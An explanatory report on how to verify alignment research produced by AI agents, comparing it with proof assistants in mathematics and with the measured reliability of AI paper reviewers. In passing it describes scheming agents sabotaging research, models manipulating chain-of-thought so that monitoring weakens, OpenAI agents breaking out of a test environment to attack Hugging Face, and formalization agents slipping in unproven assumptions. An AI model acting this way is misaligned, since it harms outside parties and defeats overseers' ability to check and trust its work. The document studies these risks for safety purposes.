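# Verifying AI-generated alignment research when automated reviewers cannot be trusted

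## What does it mean to verify alignment research done by AI?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and of testing whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run experiments and act on the results, now do a growing share, and they can produce findings faster than people can check them. Verifying a finding means establishing, without relying on the word of the AI that produced it, that the finding is true and that it supports the conclusion people want to draw from it. A second AI used to check the finding may make the same mistakes as the first, because it may have learned from much the same data. Mathematicians faced a related problem when some proofs grew too large for referees to certify, and some of them turned to software that checks every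 step. How far that solution applies to alignment research depends on what the research consists of.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can check it. They can check some of it with formal methods, as in mathematics, and some of it with experiments. They can check the rest, which he calls conceptual research, only by thinking about it.

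A theorem about debate is an example of the formal kind. Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed it in 2018, showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory. A judge who hears only one side can do this only for questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof that is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE. A reader can check the theorem's proof line by line, but the theorem does not establish whether real language models debate anything like perfectly.

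In an experiment from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a small, weak model teaches a stronger one by showing it answers, some of them wrong. The researchers then measure how well the stronger model performs. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future systems more capable than people. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with perfect teaching. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect teaching. If it reaches 75%, it has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

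Carlsmith's own essay contains a good example of a conceptual argument. He argues that people do not have to work out by themselves how to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They could first build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and let it help with the rest. He reasons that this first step cannot be harder than the whole task, because anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could also build the less capable AI. No experiment available today would confirm this, so readers have to evaluate the reasoning itself.

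### What an automated alignment researcher does

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment research with little human direction. Anthropic's experiment used nine, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a workspace for running code, a forum for sharing findings with the others, storage for its programs, and a server that returned a score for each idea it submitted. Staff gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for studying a model's internal workings or changing the weight of training examples. The agents then thought up methods, tested them, read the results and chose what to try next. They did much better than the two human researchers who had worked on the same problem, though Anthropic had picked a problem that is unusually easy to score.

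AI companies want such researchers mainly for speed. AI already helps to make AI more capable, and Carlsmith worries that there will not be enough time to make it safe if that work still has to wait for people, who are slow and scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly says that the company is building an automated AI researcher partly because the same system could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI.

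The amount of research that agents do is rising quickly. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Part of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic based the figure partly on Claude's own ratings. Both companies' figures cover AI research in general, so they do not show how much of the alignment work agents do.

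### The plan, agent by agent

What would it look like to rely on these agents for safety? Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a simplified version of a plan that several researchers have proposed. They treat AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the one before, and call the current one agent N. The plan then runs in a loop:

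1. Many copies of agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align agent N+1 and gather evidence on whether they have succeeded.
2. The team combines all the findings into an overall safety assessment of agent N+1.
3. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys agent N+1.
4. Agent N+1 joins the workforce that studies and assesses agent N+2.

The overall safety assessment is an estimate of the probability P(agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence). Bowkis and colleagues call an AI scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so an agent that only games a test occasionally does not count. The estimate should be calibrated, meaning that if assessors rate many systems as 99% likely to be safe, about 99 in 100 of them are safe. The format matters less, and the assessment can be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use),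 a risk report, a compilation of experiments, or a single expert's judgment.

Because agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to evaluate that research well enough to assess agent N+2. If agent 0, the first in the sequence, is scheming, all the later evidence is suspect. If it is not, it helps to show that agent 1 is safe, agent 1 does the same for agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each step in capability stays small enough for agent N to be able to do the work of aligning agent N+1.

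In the early stages of automation, people choose the goals, interpret the experiments and put the assessment together. OpenAI describes its present research in roughly those terms, with people setting the priorities, judging which results to pursue and deciding whether to deploy a system. Later, agents would invent new lines of research and new ways of measuring progress, and would increasingly write the assessments too. Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role at that stage to that of a funding body, which awards grants and evaluates the results.

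### Three ways the plan can fail

If agent N and its human colleagues know they have found no way to align agent N+1, that is a serious setback. But the developer can still hold agent N+1 back. The work may even be useful because, as Carlsmith points out, automated research can produce evidence of danger that helps persuade people to slow down.

Sabotage is a different kind of failure. If agent N is scheming, it may corrupt the research it hands over or withhold good work it could have done. People then need ways to detect the adversary on their research team, or to get reliable work out of it anyway.

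The plan can also fail without anyone scheming or noticing the failure. Even if the agents do the research as well as they can and people review it, the resulting assessment can be convincing but wrong. For example, the agents might design an honesty test that covers only situations in which agent N+1 has nothing to gain by lying. If agent N+1 passes and no one notices the gap, the result goes into the assessment as evidence that the agent is honest.

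From here on, this report focuses mainly on undetected honest errors of this kind, which would remain even if every saboteur were caught. Such errors also defeat the safeguard that works against the first failure. OpenAI, for example, promises to slow or stop its work whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but that promise has no effect if the company has wrongly concluded from its own research that the risk is low. Honest errors can also lead to sabotage, because developers who mistake a scheming agent for a safe one may let it help assess the next agent.

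### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Errors are much more likely to go undetected in some research tasks than in others. Bowkis and colleagues adopt alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task* has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. Examples include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy task*, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

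Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People can tell at a glance whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is difficult to state an exact rule for this. The problem is *hard-to-supervise tasks*, on which human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. Averaging more people's judgments would reduce random mistakes, but when people err in the same direction, it makes a developer more confident in the same wrong answer.

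At least two central tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise. One is working out what a measurement means. Nobody can directly observe how a very capable AI would behave when it has the chance to do serious harm, so researchers rely on proxies, which they can measure in place of the property they care about. Examples include tests of honesty, readings of a model's internal state, and trials of a safety technique on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much a good result on the proxy reveals about the property itself.

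The other is adding up evidence that is not independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each support the view that agent N+1 is not scheming, and that all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. As an illustration, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers fail independently, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the 20% is instead the chance that the shared theory is false, all ten fail together, and the chance is still 20%. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would then be far too confident, even if every paper had stated its own uncertainty correctly.

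A single project usually mixes these kinds of task. In Anthropic's experiment, raising the score was a crisp task, which is why Anthropic chose it. Deciding whether one small model teaching another is a good stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence is far from crisp. Even work that looks routine requires judgment. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which bad behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

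Figures on how fast AI research is progressing should be applied to alignment with caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by an outside evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. But The Rundown AI notes that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with less clear goals, and many of the hardest judgments in alignment lack clear goals.

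### Why alignment cannot rely on trial and error

Scientists have always made errors of judgment, and science has progressed anyway. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show that expert judgment can be unreliable and that repeated testing makes up for it. This works well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in fields such as psychology, where testing is harder.

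Errors in mathematics can also be corrected quickly. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. The mistakes did little damage beyond the time people spent repairing the papers.

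Alignment research lacks a safe feedback loop of this kind. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Charlie Griffin, 2026) explains the difficulty as a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not hold in people. Researchers who work on making AI more capable can usually find a tolerable point in between. It is hard to tell in advance whether an idea for a better training method is good, but they can eventually find out whether it improves benchmark performance, and finding out is not itself dangerous. (Griffin claims only that this feedback is safe, not that making AI more capable is.) The direct test of an alignment method for superintelligence would be to deploy the superintelligence and see what it does. If the method was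 faulty, researchers might discover the error only after the dangerous system was in use, and they might not get a second attempt.

Some feedback does exist. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and tightened its controls before resuming. People were able to learn from this by trial and error, but the error was a real attack on an outside company. Bowkis and colleagues add that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models spell out their intentions in their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. That may not last. Kahn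 reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers monitoring this reasoning less and less dependable, since newer models can manipulate it and can complete some complex tasks without it.

In Griffin's view, how much today's feedback should reassure us depends on how well lessons from present models apply to superhuman ones and how smoothly capabilities grow from one model to the next. If agent N+1 is only slightly more capable than agent N, people may discover a mistake in assessing N+1 through an incident they can contain and study. After a large jump, they may not discover the same mistake until they can no longer control the system.

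## Why did mathematicians turn to proof assistants?

OpenAI was able to withdraw its three faulty manuscripts within a day because somebody had noticed a sign error. In mathematics, finding errors is traditionally the job of referees, experts who read a paper for a journal before it is published. Expert readers can be very good at this. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Several mathematicians began checking the proof, and two months later, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, one of them asked Wiles a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor.

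The published proof ran to 129 pages, which a handful of experts could work through in a few months. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have produced some proofs that nobody can realistically check this way. To check them, some mathematicians turned to proof assistants, software that can check a proof once someone has translated it into a language the software can read, a step called *formalization*.

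### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed by hand that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. The computer then showed, for each arrangement, that any map that contains it and needs five colours can be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

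The original proof of the four color theorem took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and no referee could repeat that work with pencil and paper. The handwritten part was also hard to check because it filled hundreds of pages with diagrams. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof, gave up, and wrote a simpler one with 633 arrangements of regions to check. It still needed a computer, so readers still had to trust that the programs worked correctly.

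Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, dealt with this problem in 2005 by formalizing the simpler proof in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. He wrote the case-checking programs inside Coq and proved them correct, so Coq checked the programs as well as the mathematical argument.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which he developed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data.

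The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, assigned the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the panel's head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

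The referees had not found an error, but they could not say where one might be, so there was no obvious way to get from 99% to certainty by more reading. In 2003, Hales started a project called Flyspeck to formalize the whole proof, and guessed it would take about 20 years of one person's work. The team finished in August 2014 using two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and the paper describing the result has 22 authors. Checking one set of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Flyspeck also confirmed that Hales had left nothing out of the long list of possible counterexamples that his computer had to eliminate.

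### Voevodsky's errors

Proofs that don't rely on computer calculations can also cause trouble. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, came to worry about such proofs, starting with his own. He described two of his errors in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

One of Voevodsky's errors was in a paper from the early 1990s that other mathematicians had studied and built on. When he lectured on it in 1999 and 2000, his colleague Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma (an intermediate result) was wrong, and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was strong enough for the rest of the work.

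The other error lasted longer. In 1998, Carlos Simpson published a counterexample to a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had announced about eight years earlier. But Simpson did not identify the faulty step in their proof, so it was unclear who was wrong. Voevodsky remained convinced until 2013 that his proof was right.

Voevodsky concluded that experts hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they already know to be correct. If that is right, adding referees helps less than one might expect, because they will all tend to skip the same steps. He spent much of his remaining career developing new foundations for mathematics that would make proof assistants easier to use, and he began writing his own proofs in Coq.

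Errors in published mathematics are not rare. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five, though he does not know how many mistakes it missed. He adds that mathematicians seldom correct such mistakes in public, so often only people in the field know about them.

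### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020, Peter Scholze, another Fields Medalist, asked for help checking a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He thought it might be his most important result. He had been "obsessed with the proof" for much of 2019, and still had small doubts about it. Study groups around the world were working through the theory it belonged to, but as far as Scholze knew, all had stopped before this proof.

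Johan Commelin led a team that formalized the proof in the proof assistant Lean. By mid-2021 they had checked the part that worried Scholze most, and they completed the rest in July 2022. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, reports that the proof needed only minor corrections and that the team verified and simplified it without fully understanding it. A referee could hardly do that, because referees have to understand an argument to tell whether it works.

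### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, adapted from one of de Moura's examples:

```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The line beginning with `def` defines a natural number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. In the line beginning with `theorem`, the *statement* is `odd 3`, meaning "3 is odd". Everything after `:=` is the *proof script*, which a person or an AI writes. This script supplies k = 1 and has Lean confirm by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. The instruction `decide` is a *tactic*, a program that constructs part of a proof so the author does not have to write it out.

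A part of Lean called the *elaborator* runs the tactics and turns the script into a *proof term*, which contains the whole proof in Lean's core language. If we leave out some details that the elaborator fills in, the term looks like this:

```lean
Exists.intro 1 (of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true))
```

`Exists.intro` is the rule that you can prove something exists by giving an example. The example here is 1, and the part in brackets is the evidence that it works: a procedure for comparing numbers returns "true" when it compares 3 with 2 × 1 + 1.

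Finally, the *kernel*, a small program at Lean's core, checks the proof term. Lean treats every statement as a type, much as other programming languages have types for numbers and text, and treats a proof of the statement as an object of that type. The kernel applies a fixed set of rules to work out the proof term's type, and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. If the author had proposed k = 2, Lean would have reported an error, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

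Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so calculation alone is not enough. Another of de Moura's examples is that the square of any odd number is odd. The script starts from an arbitrary odd number n = 2k + 1 and proposes 2k² + 2k as the number that shows n² to be odd. A tactic does the algebra:

(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

The kernel checks this argument once, and it holds for every odd number.

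Lean does not let an author skip a step because it looks obvious. De Moura describes how this helped the mathematician Terence Tao find a slip in one of his own papers. A Lean tactic failed because Tao needed n − 3 to be greater than 0 but had assumed only that n was greater than 2, which allows n = 3. A human reader could easily miss this. Tao added a footnote to the published paper.

### What a reader still has to trust

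A reader who wants to be sure of an ordinary proof must check every page or trust those who did. A formal proof removes most of this work, because the kernel should reject any proof term that breaks the rules, even if the author was careless or the tactics contain mistakes. The reader still has to trust the kernel, accept a few basic axioms, and check that the statement and its definitions mean what they should, but none of this gets harder as the proof gets longer.

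A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through. Partly for this reason, people have independently written several kernels for Lean in different programming languages. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, points out that when two kernels give different results for the same proof, this can expose a bug that running either one alone would have missed.

A theorem's statement can be much shorter than its proof. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in 2026 is 13 million lines long. The statement takes up four lines and is quoted in full in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026). The theorem is that if n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers greater than 0, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Someone who has learned a little Lean can read the statement in a minute.

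### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Until recently, the obstacle to using proof assistants was the labour of formalizing proofs. Gonthier led a team that formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about symmetry whose original proof filled 255 pages. The work took more than six years, according to Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and expected it to take several years.

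In August 2026, a team of dozens of Claude agents completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested what to work on next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics.

Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others, so many agents can work on different parts at once. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before the agents tried to prove it, and this caught several false statements early. These AI reviewers did not have to be reliable, because if they approved a false statement, the agents would waste time trying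 to prove it but Lean would not accept a proof.

The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and only Lean's three standard axioms. Two external programs also checked it. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the result, and he tried to compile the code, which means having Lean check all of it. He recalls in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) that his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. After that, he was willing to say, without having read the 13 million lines, that it proves Fermat's Last Theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

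The formal proof does not certify every paper that Wiles relied on. The agents proved some of the deep theorems only in the special cases they needed, and Asher found that their intermediate results do not always match those in the literature. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error.

### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

Two months later, the company Axiom Math finished an even larger project. A *group* is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. *Finite simple groups* are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. By the classification theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The hardest part is proving that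 this list is complete.

About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof over several decades. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts it at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, although Scientific American reports that some people say it is closer to 10,000. Daniel Gorenstein declared the classification complete in 1983, but one gap remained until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it with a 1,221-page proof. *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's history of the classification, draws attention to the roles of trust and consensus in the project, and it is hard to see how mathematicians could have managed a proof of this size without them.

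Formalizing the classification seemed out of reach for people. A participant in the forum Lean Zulip (2024) called it "hopeless" because the proof is so long, and suggested it as a challenge for AI. In October 2026, engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of AI agents that formalized it in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

Some of the agents' early work was useless. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes how agents added convenient assumptions that nobody had proved. Lean accepted the results because they followed from the assumptions. But they were not the results the project needed, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them.

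The work also exposed errors in the human proof. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables, and conditions an author forgot to state. Axiom counted 34 more noteworthy departures from the published literature that it had to resolve.

One was in Aschbacher and Smith's work. According to 机器之心, the work included a lemma that two quantities were always equal, but the agents found a group for which one quantity was 1 when the equation required 2. Replacing "equal" with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument had relied on the equality, so the team had to extend another part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

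The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a result mathematicians use to show that the list is complete. Walter assumed that if you perform a certain operation on a group from a certain family, the simple groups you get also belong to that family. The agents found a counterexample. They started with the group PSL₂(49), which is in the family, and obtained PSL₂(7), which is not.

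*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem and the classification are both true and only the proof was wrong. Axiom consulted two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the agents proved a new result that let them avoid Walter's faulty step. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that did not need the new result.

The experts who trusted the classification were therefore right that its statement is true, even though one of the arguments for it had been wrong for 40 years. But before the formalization, nobody could have known whether the next error would be repairable.

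### The conditions that made this possible

The formalizers in these cases did not have to work out what their theorems meant. Kepler's conjecture gives an exact maximum density, and the classification gives an exact list. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification in Lean long before anyone had a formal proof of it, using a special axiom to leave proofs out. This was possible because group theorists already agreed on what the theorem said. Formally stating a claim such as "this AI is honest" would be much harder.

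Mathematicians also largely agree on what counts as a proof. Voevodsky and Simpson disagreed for 15 years about whether a theorem was true, but both would have accepted that a single invalid step invalidates a proof. Most mathematicians consider Lean's three axioms uncontroversial, so when the kernel accepts a proof, few will object that it started from the wrong assumptions.

Finally, the formalizers could build on a shared library of definitions. Volunteers started Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 2017, and more than 750 people have contributed to it. Its definitions are trustworthy largely because human experts have checked them carefully. Because Mathlib already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic could use a program to confirm that its agents had proved the same statement. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier projects on the theorem, and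 Axiom took about 1.2 million lines from an earlier project on the classification.

When definitions are missing from the library, readers have more to check. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard said in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom proved it. If a mistaken definition had left a real group off the list, for example, the statement would be false, and a proof should be impossible.

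Libraries of formal mathematics are growing quickly. In November 2026, Axiom released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes it as a library that researchers and AI agents can use directly in new proofs. Every definition links to the original text, so mathematicians can check it against a source they already know.

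## How reliable are AI and human reviewers of AI-written research?

Lean's kernel can reject a faulty proof without anyone having to understand it. Most alignment papers can't be checked this way, because they consist of experiments and ordinary-language arguments about what the results mean. Somebody has to read them and judge whether the conclusions follow, and agents can write papers faster than people can read them. Conferences with a similar problem have started to use *automated reviewers*, AI models that judge whether research is sound. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI had an AI system review all 22,977 main-track submissions for its 2026 meeting. In a survey afterwards, participants preferred the AI's reviews to human ones on technical accuracy. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), they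 also noticed that it misread some equations and tables and had trouble telling serious problems from minor ones. But a survey like this can't measure how many errors the reviews missed.

### Do AI reviewers reach the same verdicts as people?

Researchers often test an automated reviewer by comparing its decisions with people's. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* for a reviewer they built to grade the output of The AI Scientist, which carries out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. The reviewer is a language model that writes five separate reviews of a paper, then reads them all and accepts or rejects the paper, as the official who makes the final decision at a conference would.

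The team ran this reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and measured its *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of how often it accepts papers that the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. Flipping a coin would score about 50%. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which the model may have seen in training, and 66% on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, but on different papers.

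The averages are similar, but the rates behind them are not:

| Reviewer | Accepts papers the conference accepted | Rejects papers the conference rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The automated reviewer approved about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while human reviewers approved only 17% of the papers rejected at NeurIPS. Accepting a weak paper at a conference may do no more harm than rejecting a good one, but in a safety assessment, accepting a faulty finding that a system is safe is much worse than rejecting a sound one.

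Matching human verdicts is also a modest achievement, because human verdicts vary widely. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Kim and colleagues point out that both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Even when two reviewers agree that a paper is bad, they can name entirely different problems.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue that AI reviewers should not aim to imitate human scores at all. Human reviewers are short of time, so they verify some papers properly and judge the rest by proxies, such as small benchmark gains or an appearance of technical depth. In a simple mathematical model, let q be the fraction of papers that reviewers verify. Let r be the variance of the errors in their proxy judgments, divided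 by the variance of the papers' true quality. The correlation between scores and true quality is then

1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r).

If reviewers verify every paper, q and the correlation are both 1. If they verify a fifth of the papers and r is 4, the correlation falls to about 0.53. An AI that learns to predict these scores also learns to imitate the proxy judgments, and the number of papers verified does not increase.

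In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) show that an AI reviewer can be good at picking out the weaker of two papers and still miss most of the errors in a paper. They first took pairs of papers in which one had done better by measures such as citations, awards and review scores, and checked whether the AI reviewer made more comments on the weaker one. They then planted errors in other papers and counted how many the reviewer caught. With a single plain prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked out the weaker paper 80% of the time but caught only 31% of the planted errors. The best combination they tested, GPT-5.5 running inside an open-source system called OpenAIReview, scored 83% on the first test and 71.6% on the second.

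In *MLReplicate* (2026), Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues gave six AI research systems short specifications based on eight award-winning machine-learning papers and had them do the research and write it up. A panel of three AI reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 manuscripts that qualified for review. Human experts who read those ten mostly recommended rejection, and they flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations.

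The correlation between the overall ratings from people and from AI was only 0.29. That is weak evidence, because it is not statistically significant and comes from ten papers that the AI reviewers had already accepted. For soundness alone, the correlation was 0.77. The AI reviewers therefore seem to have been somewhat able to tell which papers were sounder, but accepted papers too readily. The problem may be smaller than these results suggest, because the experts knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious, and the research systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o.

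*BadScientist* (2025) reports that AI reviewers of fabricated papers frequently raised integrity concerns and still recommended acceptance. An AI wrote those papers to deceive, and deliberate sabotage is probably harder to catch than honest error. But a reviewer whose verdict doesn't reflect its own concerns is a problem whether the flaws are deliberate or accidental, especially if a developer reads only the verdict.

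### How many errors do AI reviewers catch?

A more direct test is to put a known error into a paper and see whether the review changes. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to introduce faulty reasoning into 133 published AI papers. For example, it changed a claim of correlation into a claim of causation, or added a result that no experiment supported. For comparison, they made harmless changes, such as switching between American and British spelling.

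They then checked whether the reviews had more comments about soundness, fewer positive statements, or lower scores. None of the AI reviewers reacted significantly more to the faulty reasoning than to the harmless changes. To make sure their method could detect a reaction, they also simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the error and lowered its score, and the difference was clear.

Those AI reviewers used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. Newer models do much better on a somewhat different test, which counts an error as caught if the review mentions it anywhere, whatever the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues used this test on papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak,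 2026) planted them in ten psychology papers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes that had led to corrections or retractions.

| Study | Errors | Caught by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | 71.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | 70.6% |
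| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | 81.1% |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, equations and proofs | 89.7% |

These tests used models from mid-2026 or earlier, so current models probably catch more.

How much a reviewer catches depends heavily on which checks it performs. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that can run programs and look up papers. When they asked it to write referee reports on astrophysics papers, it only read the papers and replied, and it caught 29% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to check the numbers and caught 61%. It still never looked up a cited paper to see whether the citing paper described it correctly, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, the team's own system, always reads the cited papers and caught 47% of the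 citation errors.

Litvak found that AI reviewers can fail to notice when a paper leaves out important information, and better instructions may not fix this. His first set of errors was too easy, so he also deleted important information from the papers. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. One deletion removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader cannot rule out that they reported only the results that looked best, but no system flagged this.

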